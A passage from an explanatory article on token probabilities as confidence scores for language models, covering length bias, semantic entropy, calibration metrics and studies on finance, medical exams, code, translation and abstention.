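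Length can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. Longer solutions to the mathematics problems were wrong more often, probably because harder problems need more steps. For tasks like this, the researchers fit a second line relating answer quality to length and add that part of the length effect back to the score, which requires some graded answers. This correction improved perplexity by 0.09 on the mathematics problems but did not improve sequence probability, whose penalty on long answers may already have been useful there. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length means assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That depends on the task, so no single formula is always right.

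Length bias can also distort the tests used to compare scores. Many studies mark a free-form answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, which tends to favour short answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random marking errors only add noise to AUROC, while errors related to the confidence score shift AUROC systematically. So a score that penalises length will look better than it is if the marking also penalises length.

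They showed this by using the length of an answer as its confidence score. Length did about as well as serious methods when answers were marked by shared words or by similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when another language model marked them. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and their judgments agreed best with those of the language models. Rankings of confidence scores are therefore somewhat suspect when they come from studies that marked answers by word overlap.

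### Wording and relevance

Suppose a user asks what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, and the model replies that on that date he and Buzz Aldrin became the first people to land on the Moon. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) uses this example to show that most of an answer can be irrelevant to the question. The date repeats the question and the user didn't ask about Aldrin, but the tokens for both affect the sequence probability as much as the tokens for the Moon landing. Unusual phrasing lowers a correct answer's score for the same reason.

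Relevance weighting gives each token a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

Equal weights give the length-normalised probability, which is 0.62 for the short answer in the table. If the low-probability last token matters most and has a weight of 0.7, while the others have 0.1 each, the score falls to 0.31. If that token is only an odd choice of word, and the weight of 0.7 belongs instead to one of the tokens with probability 0.9, the score rises to 0.77.

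Finding the weights is difficult. An earlier method, TokenSAR, deletes one token at a time and uses a second model to measure how much the meaning changes. Lin and colleagues object that deleting part of a word leaves nonsense, that a long answer needs many comparisons, and that the method ignores the question. For example, the date of the moon landing is essential when the user asks when Armstrong landed, but irrelevant when the user asks what he did.

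Their own method takes the weights from attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each earlier token influences what a model computes next. They ask the model whether its answer is correct, ignore the reply, and record how much attention the end of this prompt gives to each token of the answer. A model has many attention units, called heads (1,024 in Mistral-7B), and most do unrelated work such as tracking grammar. So the researchers test every head on 1,000 questions with known answers and average the weights from the ten heads that best separate right answers from wrong ones. The heads ranked very similarly on new questions from the same dataset. The approach is sensible, but it requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, which few commercial services provide.

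### Semantic entropy

Relevance weighting still scores one wording at a time. Semantic entropy instead adds the probabilities of different wordings with the same meaning, as the previous section did for single words such as "rise" and "increase". Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The calculation has four steps.

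1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten at a temperature of 1, and separately generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they add up to 1.
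4. Calculate the entropy of the groups: H = −Σ P(group) ln P(group).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and the sampled answers are "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.3. Treating them as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. The first two imply each other, so they form one group with a probability of 0.7, and the entropy falls to 0.61. The remaining uncertainty is whether the answer is Paris or Lyon, which is what the user cares about.

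The second step needs the question as context, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. Either a smaller model trained to detect entailment or a general chatbot can do the comparisons. The model needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand, their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found somewhat lower agreement with a human's groupings, between 80% and 89% of pairs of answers.

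The rescaling in the third step is needed when the answers' probabilities are length-normalised, because the totals can then exceed 1. The fourth step also changed between the two papers. The 2023 formula averaged −ln P over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. For the Paris example, the 2023 formula gives 0.78 nats and the 2024 formula gives 0.61.

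Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that needs no token probabilities. It estimates each group's probability as its share of the sampled answers, so seven answers meaning Paris and three meaning Lyon again give 0.61 nats. This version works with the many commercial models that no longer return log-probabilities, and it performed about as well in their tests. Ten samples give only a crude estimate, however, because an alternative answer with a 5% probability will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

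In both papers, semantic entropy ranked answers better than ordinary entropy did, although the 2023 paper graded answers by word overlap. Semantic entropy can only detect answers that vary between samples, so it is zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any one answer, so in the example "Paris" and "Lyon" have the same value, 0.61 nats. To score one answer, a developer can use the probability of its group, which is 0.7 for Paris and 0.3 for Lyon.

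The score depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model said that a television service launched in 1998 in one sample and on 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes one alternative, which uses the degree of similarity between each pair of answers instead of all-or-nothing groups.

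The opposite error, putting different answers in the same group, is worse because it hides disagreement. Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment models can't reliably distinguish programs that do different things. Most of the programs a model wrote for a task therefore ended up in one group, and the entropy was low whether or not the code worked. Asking a language model whether two programs would always produce the same output gave much more useful groups.

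Whole paragraphs need another step, since two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and differ on others, or cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to every question and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They averaged the results across each claim's questions to get a score for that claim. Unlike a single score for the whole biography, these scores show a user which claims to doubt.

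### Answers that follow written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a short answer. Scoring only the answer avoids most of the problems of length and wording, but the answer's probability depends on the reasoning before it, as it does for one-token answers.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions a cut in interest rates and asks for a one-sentence forecast of the S&P 500, an American share index, ending in "positive" or "negative". A model that answers at once may strongly favour "positive", because shares usually rise after rate cuts. But if the first token it samples is "While", the sentence may continue "While rate cuts often lead to short-term gains", explain that investors had expected more, and end in "negative". The probability of "negative" may then be very high, because it follows naturally from the rest of the sentence.

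They express this as a decomposition of the last token's entropy. Call the prompt P, the last token F, and the tokens before it S₁ to Sₙ:

H(F | P) = H(F | S₁, …, Sₙ, P) + Σᵢ I(F; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁, P)

The left side is the uncertainty about the last token before the model has written anything. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains once the rest of the text is fixed. Each of the other terms is a mutual information, which measures how much learning one earlier token reduces uncertainty about the last one, and none of these terms can be negative.

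Suppose 60% of a model's runs produce reasoning that favours "positive", 40% produce reasoning that favours "negative", and the favoured word then has a probability of 0.99. Before the model starts, "positive" has a probability of 0.598 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Once the reasoning is written, the entropy is only 0.06 nats. The rest of the initial entropy comes from the choice of reasoning, which the answer token's probability doesn't reflect. To measure how consistently the model reaches the same answer, a developer has to sample several complete runs and compare their answers.

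Chen and colleagues also argue that writing more tokens increases the last token's total uncertainty, so prompts should ask for the important answer early and in a compact form. The decomposition doesn't prove this, because it divides up the uncertainty for a text of a given length but doesn't compare texts of different lengths. A model that has to multiply 17 by 24 immediately may spread its probability over several numbers, but if it works through the steps first, it may reach 408 in nearly every run. The total uncertainty is then lower after reasoning. Chen and colleagues accept that good intermediate steps can make the final answer more accurate, and they recommend keeping the reasoning separate from the answer instead of avoiding it.

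### Do the probabilities matter, or only the number of tokens?

Another option is to score the reasoning along with the answer. Averaging over all the tokens works badly for calibration, because most of them are routine and have probabilities near 1. The UQAC method uses attention to trace back from the answer to the reasoning tokens that influenced it most, then multiplies their probabilities. The product depends on both the probabilities and the number of tokens selected. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two effects.

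A pilot study on the Qwen2.5 models tested two variants of UQAC that kept its selected tokens but replaced their probabilities. The first replaced each one with the average token probability over the whole response. If that average is 0.95, multiplying it once for each selected token gives a score of 0.77 for five tokens and 0.36 for twenty. The second used one constant for all of a model's responses on a given test, so the score depended only on the number of selected tokens. Both variants were generally better calibrated than the original.

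Divergent Token Confidence scores a response by running a second model over it and counting the divergent tokens, which are those where the two models' probability distributions differ by more than a set threshold. The simple version starts at a confidence of 0.95 and subtracts 0.09 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05. A second version raises the response's average token probability to the power n + 4, where n is the number of divergent tokens.

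They tested eight downloadable models on four sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| Average token probability | 0.424 | 0.727 |
| UQAC | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| UQAC with the average substituted | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Count combined with average probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |

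Much of the improvement in calibration may come from lower scores alone. Li and colleagues balanced their test data so that about half of the answers were right, whatever the model's real accuracy. A score of 0.5 for every answer would therefore have had an ECE near zero. The average token probability did badly because it was above 0.9 for most answers. Multiplying the token probabilities instead gives lower scores, because each is below 1. The improvement might not carry over to a model that is right 90% of the time.

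AUROC is a fairer test here because, with it, balancing the data doesn't favour low scores. Substituting the average raised UQAC's AUROC from 0.616 to 0.667, which supports the claim that the selected tokens' probabilities added little. But the length-normalised probability of the whole response ranked answers better than either version, so selecting tokens this way made the ranking worse.

Token probabilities may still be useful. Adding the average probability to the count of divergent tokens raised AUROC from 0.753 to 0.808. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, since the count has only eleven possible scores and treats ten divergent tokens the same as fifty. The count is also calculated from token probabilities, using two models instead of one.

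A count of tokens could predict errors only because longer responses contain more tokens of every kind and are wrong more often. Li and colleagues checked this for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the MATH-500 test. Accuracy fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to below 30% with eleven or more. When they divided the count by the length of the reasoning, accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the lowest tenth of responses to about 50% in the highest, so length doesn't fully explain why divergent tokens predict errors. They didn't report the same check for the tokens that UQAC selects, so the pilot result could still be partly an effect of length.

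## How well do the scores predict which answers are right?

Researchers have tested token probabilities on share prices, medical exams, mathematics, computer code and translation. In most tests, the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. The scores were also usually too high. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. The newest commercial models don't return log-probabilities, so outside researchers can't run the same tests on them.

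### Share prices

Chen and colleagues tested inner confidence on 100,000 Reuters news items, each about a single company. The items appeared between October 2023, GPT-4o's training cutoff, and December 2024, so the model's training data could not have included the outcomes. GPT-4o classified each item as good or bad for the company's share price. An answer counted as right if the price moved in the predicted direction between the opening and close of trading that day.

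When GPT-4o's answers were sorted by inner confidence into five equal groups, accuracy rose with each group, from about 51% in the lowest, hardly better than a coin toss, to 64.7% in the highest.

The difference between the top and bottom fifths has a t-statistic of 28, where 2 is the usual standard for a significant result. The calculation treats every item as independent, but on almost a third of the company-days several items shared one price movement. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, though a gap this large is still very unlikely to be chance.

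However, the score only weakly ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. If accuracy rose in equal steps from one fifth to the next, the AUROC would be only about 0.56. This is partly because share prices move for many reasons besides the news, so even a perfect reader of the news would often predict them wrongly.

The scores are also far too high to read as success rates. With the variants of this prompt described earlier, GPT-4o gave its chosen label an average probability of about 0.98, but even the highest-scoring fifth of its answers were right less than two thirds of the time.

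This first test measures GPT-4o's ability to read news more than its ability to forecast. The items appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so part of each day's price movement came before the news, and an item could have reported that movement. A second experiment used overnight news to predict the next day's trading. Each morning, a simulated portfolio bought the shares whose news GPT-4o judged good and sold short those whose news it judged bad (a short sale makes money if the price falls). It closed all positions at the end of the day.

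Chen and colleagues compared a portfolio based on all the news with one based only on news above a confidence threshold and another based only on news below it. Every month they reset the threshold to the value that would have worked best over the previous three months. On average it excluded 18% of the news. They judged the portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns.

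| | High confidence | All news | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 49.6% | 39.6% | −9.8% |
| Volatility | 9.6% | 9.3% | 25.2% |
| Sharpe ratio | 5.15 | 4.24 | −0.39 |
| Average number of shares held | 482 | 526 | 112 |

These returns are before trading costs, which Chen and colleagues expect to be high because the portfolio changes every day. A return of 49.6% a year is about 0.20% per trading day, so costs of 0.20% a day would eliminate it. The profits also came largely from shares that are expensive to trade. The high-confidence portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 5.02 among the smaller half of companies and 2.35 among the larger half. Most of the profit came from short sales, which require borrowing shares for a fee.

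This does little to weaken the comparison between the portfolios. Costs would reduce the returns of the high-confidence and all-news portfolios by similar amounts, so the high-confidence one would probably still do better, even if neither made money.

With only fifteen months of daily returns, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.9, so the low-confidence result of −0.39 is compatible with a modest profit as well as a loss. The gap between 5.15 and 4.24 is better established, with a t-statistic of 2.84, because the two portfolios hold mostly the same shares and much of the noise cancels out. The gap also persisted when Chen and colleagues used fixed thresholds and when they added the year before the training cutoff, although GPT-4o's training data may have included that year's outcomes.

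Inner confidence was also lower for news that investors seem to have found hard to interpret. Items were less likely to score above the median if they came with unusually heavy trading or were followed by large price swings over the next 30 days. Both effects were small. The odds of an above-median score fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in trading volume and by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in volatility. Scores tended to be high for news about lawsuits and low for news about research or news conferences.

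### Exam questions

Token probabilities rank answers much better on exam questions, which have definite answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models replied with a letter and a declared confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used the letter's token probability as the score, without renormalising over the options.

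The AUROC of the answer letter's probability ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. Declared confidence did worse for every model, with values between 0.51 and 0.70. Entropy did about as well as the letter's probability. Perplexity over the whole reply did worse, probably because most of the reply was a fixed template unrelated to medicine.

For each model, the researchers also found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for four models.

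| Model | AUROC | Accuracy above threshold | Accuracy below threshold | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 98% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.84 | 96% | 59% | 66% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.76 | 85% | 47% | 60% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 82% | 45% | 44% |

GPT-4o got 11% of all the questions wrong. Accepting only the answers above the threshold cut the error rate to 2%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the right answers. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report accuracy, which makes the results look better than they should, though the effect should be small with this many questions.

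GPT-4o's best threshold rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 0.99 fell below it, in the group that was right only 66% of the time. Someone who picked a threshold of 0.95 because it sounds safe would have accepted many answers from that group.

The more accurate models generally had better rankings, and scores were less useful where a model was weak. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of Chinese text in the training data. The scores therefore tend to be least useful for the models that make the most mistakes, which is where users most need a warning.

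The American questions had been public since 2020, so the models may have seen them in training. An AUROC of 0.87 on these questions doesn't show how well the score would rank answers to new ones.

### Computer code

Better models' scores aren't always better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Bouchard and colleagues tested five commercial models on 1,711 programming problems and checked most of the programs with unit tests. For the database language SQL, they compared each query's output with a reference solution's. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

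| Language | Problems | Length-normalised probability | Minimum token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Java | 386 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.60–0.71 |
| SQL | 270 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, more than any other model, but its length-normalised probability had the lowest AUROC on them, at 0.58. Its minimum token probability did much better, at 0.76. Averaging over routine tokens may have hidden the one doubtful choice that broke a program.

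A variant of the minimum worked even better. It scores the whole program by the uncertainty at the position where the entropy over the most probable tokens is highest. It was the best token-probability score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.53 on SQL. With only 270 problems, the standard error is about 0.035, so this result is indistinguishable from chance. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax makes most tokens highly probable whether or not the query is right. A query that filters on the wrong column can follow the syntax as well as the correct one.

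### Why a good ranking can come with bad numbers

In the medical study, every model tended to be overconfident. The average gap between score and accuracy was under 10 points for GPT-4o, over 30 for GPT-3.5 and over 40 for Phi-3-Mini.

Gemma 2-9b's scores were useful for ranking its answers but poorly calibrated. Their AUROC was 0.74, so they separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But their Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a score of 0.5, so anyone who treated them as literal probabilities would have been better off ignoring them. Recalibration, which the next section covers, can correct the probabilities.

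Written reasoning can raise the scores on mathematics problems. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models on three sets of these problems. The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a numerical answer. The site of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has a nearly identical abstract under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.

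Ma and colleagues compared scores that need only the original answer with scores that need extra computation. The first kind averages token probabilities over either the final answer or the whole response. One method of the second kind asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of "True" as the score. The other keeps the written reasoning fixed and recalculates the answer's token probabilities several times, switching off random parts of the network each time (dropout). It gives a low score if the probabilities change a lot.

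The table shows the ECE of each score for two of the models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard is a version of it with larger numbers.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Final answer | Whole response | "True" or "False" | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
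| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 96% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

For the Qwen model, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final answer equals the error rate, which is 4.2% on GSM8K and 19% on GSMHard. This means the score was close to 1 for practically every answer, right or wrong, because the written reasoning had usually already determined the number.

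Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using only the final answer in all 15 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues also found that the average token probability gradually rises during responses that end in a right answer and falls during those that end in a wrong one. The token probabilities in the reasoning therefore contain some of the information about whether the answer is right.

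The good calibration of the whole-response score on GSM8K may be partly luck, because a score that is usually around 0.8 looks well calibrated on any test where the model is right about 80% of the time. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the accuracy, so Llama's average score on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. If the model was overconfident throughout GSMHard, its average score there was 0.81, so the score hardly changed while accuracy fell from 82% to 35%.

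Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it needs about five extra passes through the model and access to its internals. Ma and colleagues also selected a separate dropout rate for each model and test, which makes the comparison with untuned scores somewhat unfair. The true-or-false question is easier to use. Adding it to the end of the original response gave a similar ECE to submitting everything again, with 88% fewer extra tokens to process.

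Translation is an exception to the general overconfidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared two models' token probabilities with errors that human annotators had marked in translations from English into five languages. The probabilities tended to be too low, probably because correct words share probability with their synonyms.

The scores were also poor at finding errors. Marashian and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Token probability had an average F1 of 0.12 for both models, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for random guessing. A translator who checked only the words this method flagged would miss many mistakes or waste a lot of time on correct words.

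### Predicting when a model will abstain

Some systems let the model decide whether to give its answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied whether token probabilities predict that decision. They showed two patches of visual noise to Qwen 2.5 7B, a model that accepts images, and asked it which had the higher contrast. Their score was the difference between the logits of the two answers, which ranks responses in the same order as inner confidence when there are only two answers.

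The model was then given its own answer and asked whether to output it or abstain. The prompt told it to abstain unless the answer had a 60% chance of being right, and added that abstaining would disappoint the user. The logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840. The difference in contrast between the patches, which determines how hard the question is, had an AUROC of 0.796. Using both gave 0.843, so adding the contrast to the logit difference barely improved the prediction.

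The 0.840 measures how well the score predicts the model's behaviour. The score predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.907 on the same kind of question.

The model abstained on 87.7% of the questions. The answers it did give were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers. But the answers it withheld had been right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the prompt. Abstaining removed nearly all of its errors, but also about 87% of its right answers. The model was sensible in which answers it chose to withhold first, but the threshold it applied had little to do with the one in the prompt.

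Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's decisions with a simple rule that rejects the answers with the lowest scores. The two agreed on 91.6% of the questions, but two unrelated rules that each reject 87.7% of the answers would already agree 78% of the time.

The researchers had picked the 60% instruction by trial and error, because stricter wording made the model abstain almost always and more permissive wording made it answer almost always. The experiment is good evidence that the score is related to the decision to abstain in this model on this task, but a developer shouldn't expect a similar abstention rate elsewhere.

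### How the tests can mislead

Santilli and colleagues found that scores and marking methods share a length bias. A small example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. A score that always rates short answers higher doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the marking program, which compares each answer with a short reference answer, wrongly fails 20 of the right long answers. It records 50 short and 30 long answers as right, and 50 short and 70 long answers as wrong. These marking errors alone raise the score's AUROC to 0.60, which is higher than several of the results for Java and SQL.

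One-letter answers avoid this problem, and running a program is a better check than comparing its wording with a reference. But a program can pass every unit test and still contain a bug, as Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge. Ma and colleagues extracted the final answers to the mathematics problems automatically by looking for a fixed marker, so a right answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong.

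Comparisons between models can mislead because several measures depend heavily on accuracy. On SVAMP, the third set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B-Thinking had a final-answer ECE of only 0.028 because it was right 97% of the time and nearly every score was close to 1. In the translation study, where only about 5% of the tokens were wrong, a score of 0.95 for every token would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

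The Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. GPT-4o's token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.09 on the medical questions, the lowest, and so the best, of the nine models. But GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.89 would have produced a Brier score of 0.098. Its declared confidence had a score of 0.10. Token probabilities and declared confidence therefore look almost equally good by this measure, although their AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.70 respectively. Papers that report a Brier score or an ECE should also report the result for a constant confidence.

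AUROC depends on the mix of questions. If a test combines very easy questions with very hard ones, a score can do well just by separating the easy from the hard. In the contrast experiment, the difference between the patches predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, without any information about the model. Much of the score's 0.907 could therefore have come from how hard the questions were. That may be good enough for a developer whose users also ask a mix of easy and hard questions, but the AUROC will be lower if the users' questions are all about equally hard.

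Kumaran and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty and found that answers with larger logit differences were still more likely to be right. They also asked the model which of two cities had the larger population, a task that relies on memory. It was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons, but among pairs with similar population ratios, answers with larger logit differences were again more likely to be right.

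## Why do token probabilities track correctness at all, and what does later training change?

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, not to estimate whether its answers are right. The resulting base model often has well-calibrated token probabilities because the penalty used in pretraining is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. Much of post-training uses rewards without this property, and the resulting models are usually overconfident.

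### Why honest probabilities have the lowest loss

The penalty for each token, called log loss, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 4.61 when q is 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains many similar questions. The next token is "yes" for 70% of them and "no" for 30%, and the model can't tell which are which. If it gives "yes" a probability of q every time, its average loss is:

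L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is negative below q = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it. The loss is therefore lowest at q = 0.7, where the model's probability equals the true frequency. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another example.

| Probability of "yes" | Average log loss | Share of sampled answers that are right |
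|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 69.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 70% |

The values in the last column are for a model that draws its answers at random with these probabilities. They rise until the probability of "yes" reaches 1, so a developer who rewarded only right answers would push the model to answer "yes" every time.

Log loss also encourages the model to discriminate between answers that are more and less likely to be correct. If it can separate questions where "yes" is right 70% of the time from questions where "yes" is right 95% of the time, it gets the lowest loss by giving "yes" a different probability in each group. How well these probabilities rank answers depends on how many such differences the model can detect.

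No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but calibration requires much less. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. If there are two possible outcomes, lowering that confidence to 60% would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make a correction this simple, even if the model doesn't know enough to answer more of the questions correctly.

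### What the training text guarantees

Log loss rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match how often text continues in each way. Those probabilities match the truth only where the text does. A model trained on writers who seldom mention yellow bananas can therefore be perfectly calibrated to their writing and still be wrong about what color bananas usually are.

Exam questions are a favourable case, because the letter after "Answer:" in a published exam is usually the right one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

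When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Models are evidently better calibrated when comparing given answers than when judging whether any of them is right.

Calibration can also get worse over a long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model's entropy per token matched its log loss at first but rose as the text got longer. During pretraining the model predicts tokens that follow human writing, but when it generates text it continues its own, so small errors accumulate and lead to contexts unlike those in training.

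### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration makes some hallucinations (plausible but false statements) unavoidable in a base model, even if the training text contains no errors.

Their argument turns the model into a test of whether statements are valid. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. Applying the test to an equal mix of true statements and random errors gives a misclassification rate. With V as the number of valid answers, they prove that:

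hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

Birthdays are a good example because no pattern links a name to a date. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but the model has learned nothing about the people. It should then give every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the true statements and none of the false ones, for a misclassification rate of one half. Since δ is zero, the formula gives a hallucination rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

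Real training text does contain some people's birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear exactly once to estimate how often a base model will get birthdays wrong. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know".

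The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it models its training text poorly and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues have shown that avoiding errors conflicts with matching the text, and developers can choose to match it less closely.

The result is less worrying for someone who can read the token probabilities. Each date in the example has a probability of about 0.003, which correctly shows that the answer is a guess. But the theorem doesn't guarantee such useful scores in general, because δ checks calibration at only one threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

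### When calibration extends to meanings

Log loss scores exact tokens, but users care about what an answer means. Nakkiran and colleagues studied when calibration extends from tokens to meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of the form "when the leading meaning has 70%, lower it to 60%" could reduce its log loss. They then argue, with only partial proofs, that pretrained models should meet this condition whenever such rules are easy to learn.

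Such a rule is hard to apply one token at a time. To make answers meaning "Paris" less likely, a model has to adjust the probabilities of the first tokens of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" before it has written any of them. To do this, it must predict from the question alone what share of its answers will have each meaning. A model could plausibly do that for the capital of France, but not for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working.

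The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after written reasoning, or after training that doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, using models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others.

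Base models that reasoned in writing about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right even when it appeared in only a modest majority of the samples, or in less than half. By contrast, the probability of a single answer token is usually close to 1 after reasoning, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will follow.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated. The test covered only Qwen2.5 models and school mathematics problems, so it provides limited support for the explanation.

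### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training covers several methods with different effects. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, usually still with log loss. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

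Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rates before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the change in six newer models. They tested each base model and its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. They ran the tuned version with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

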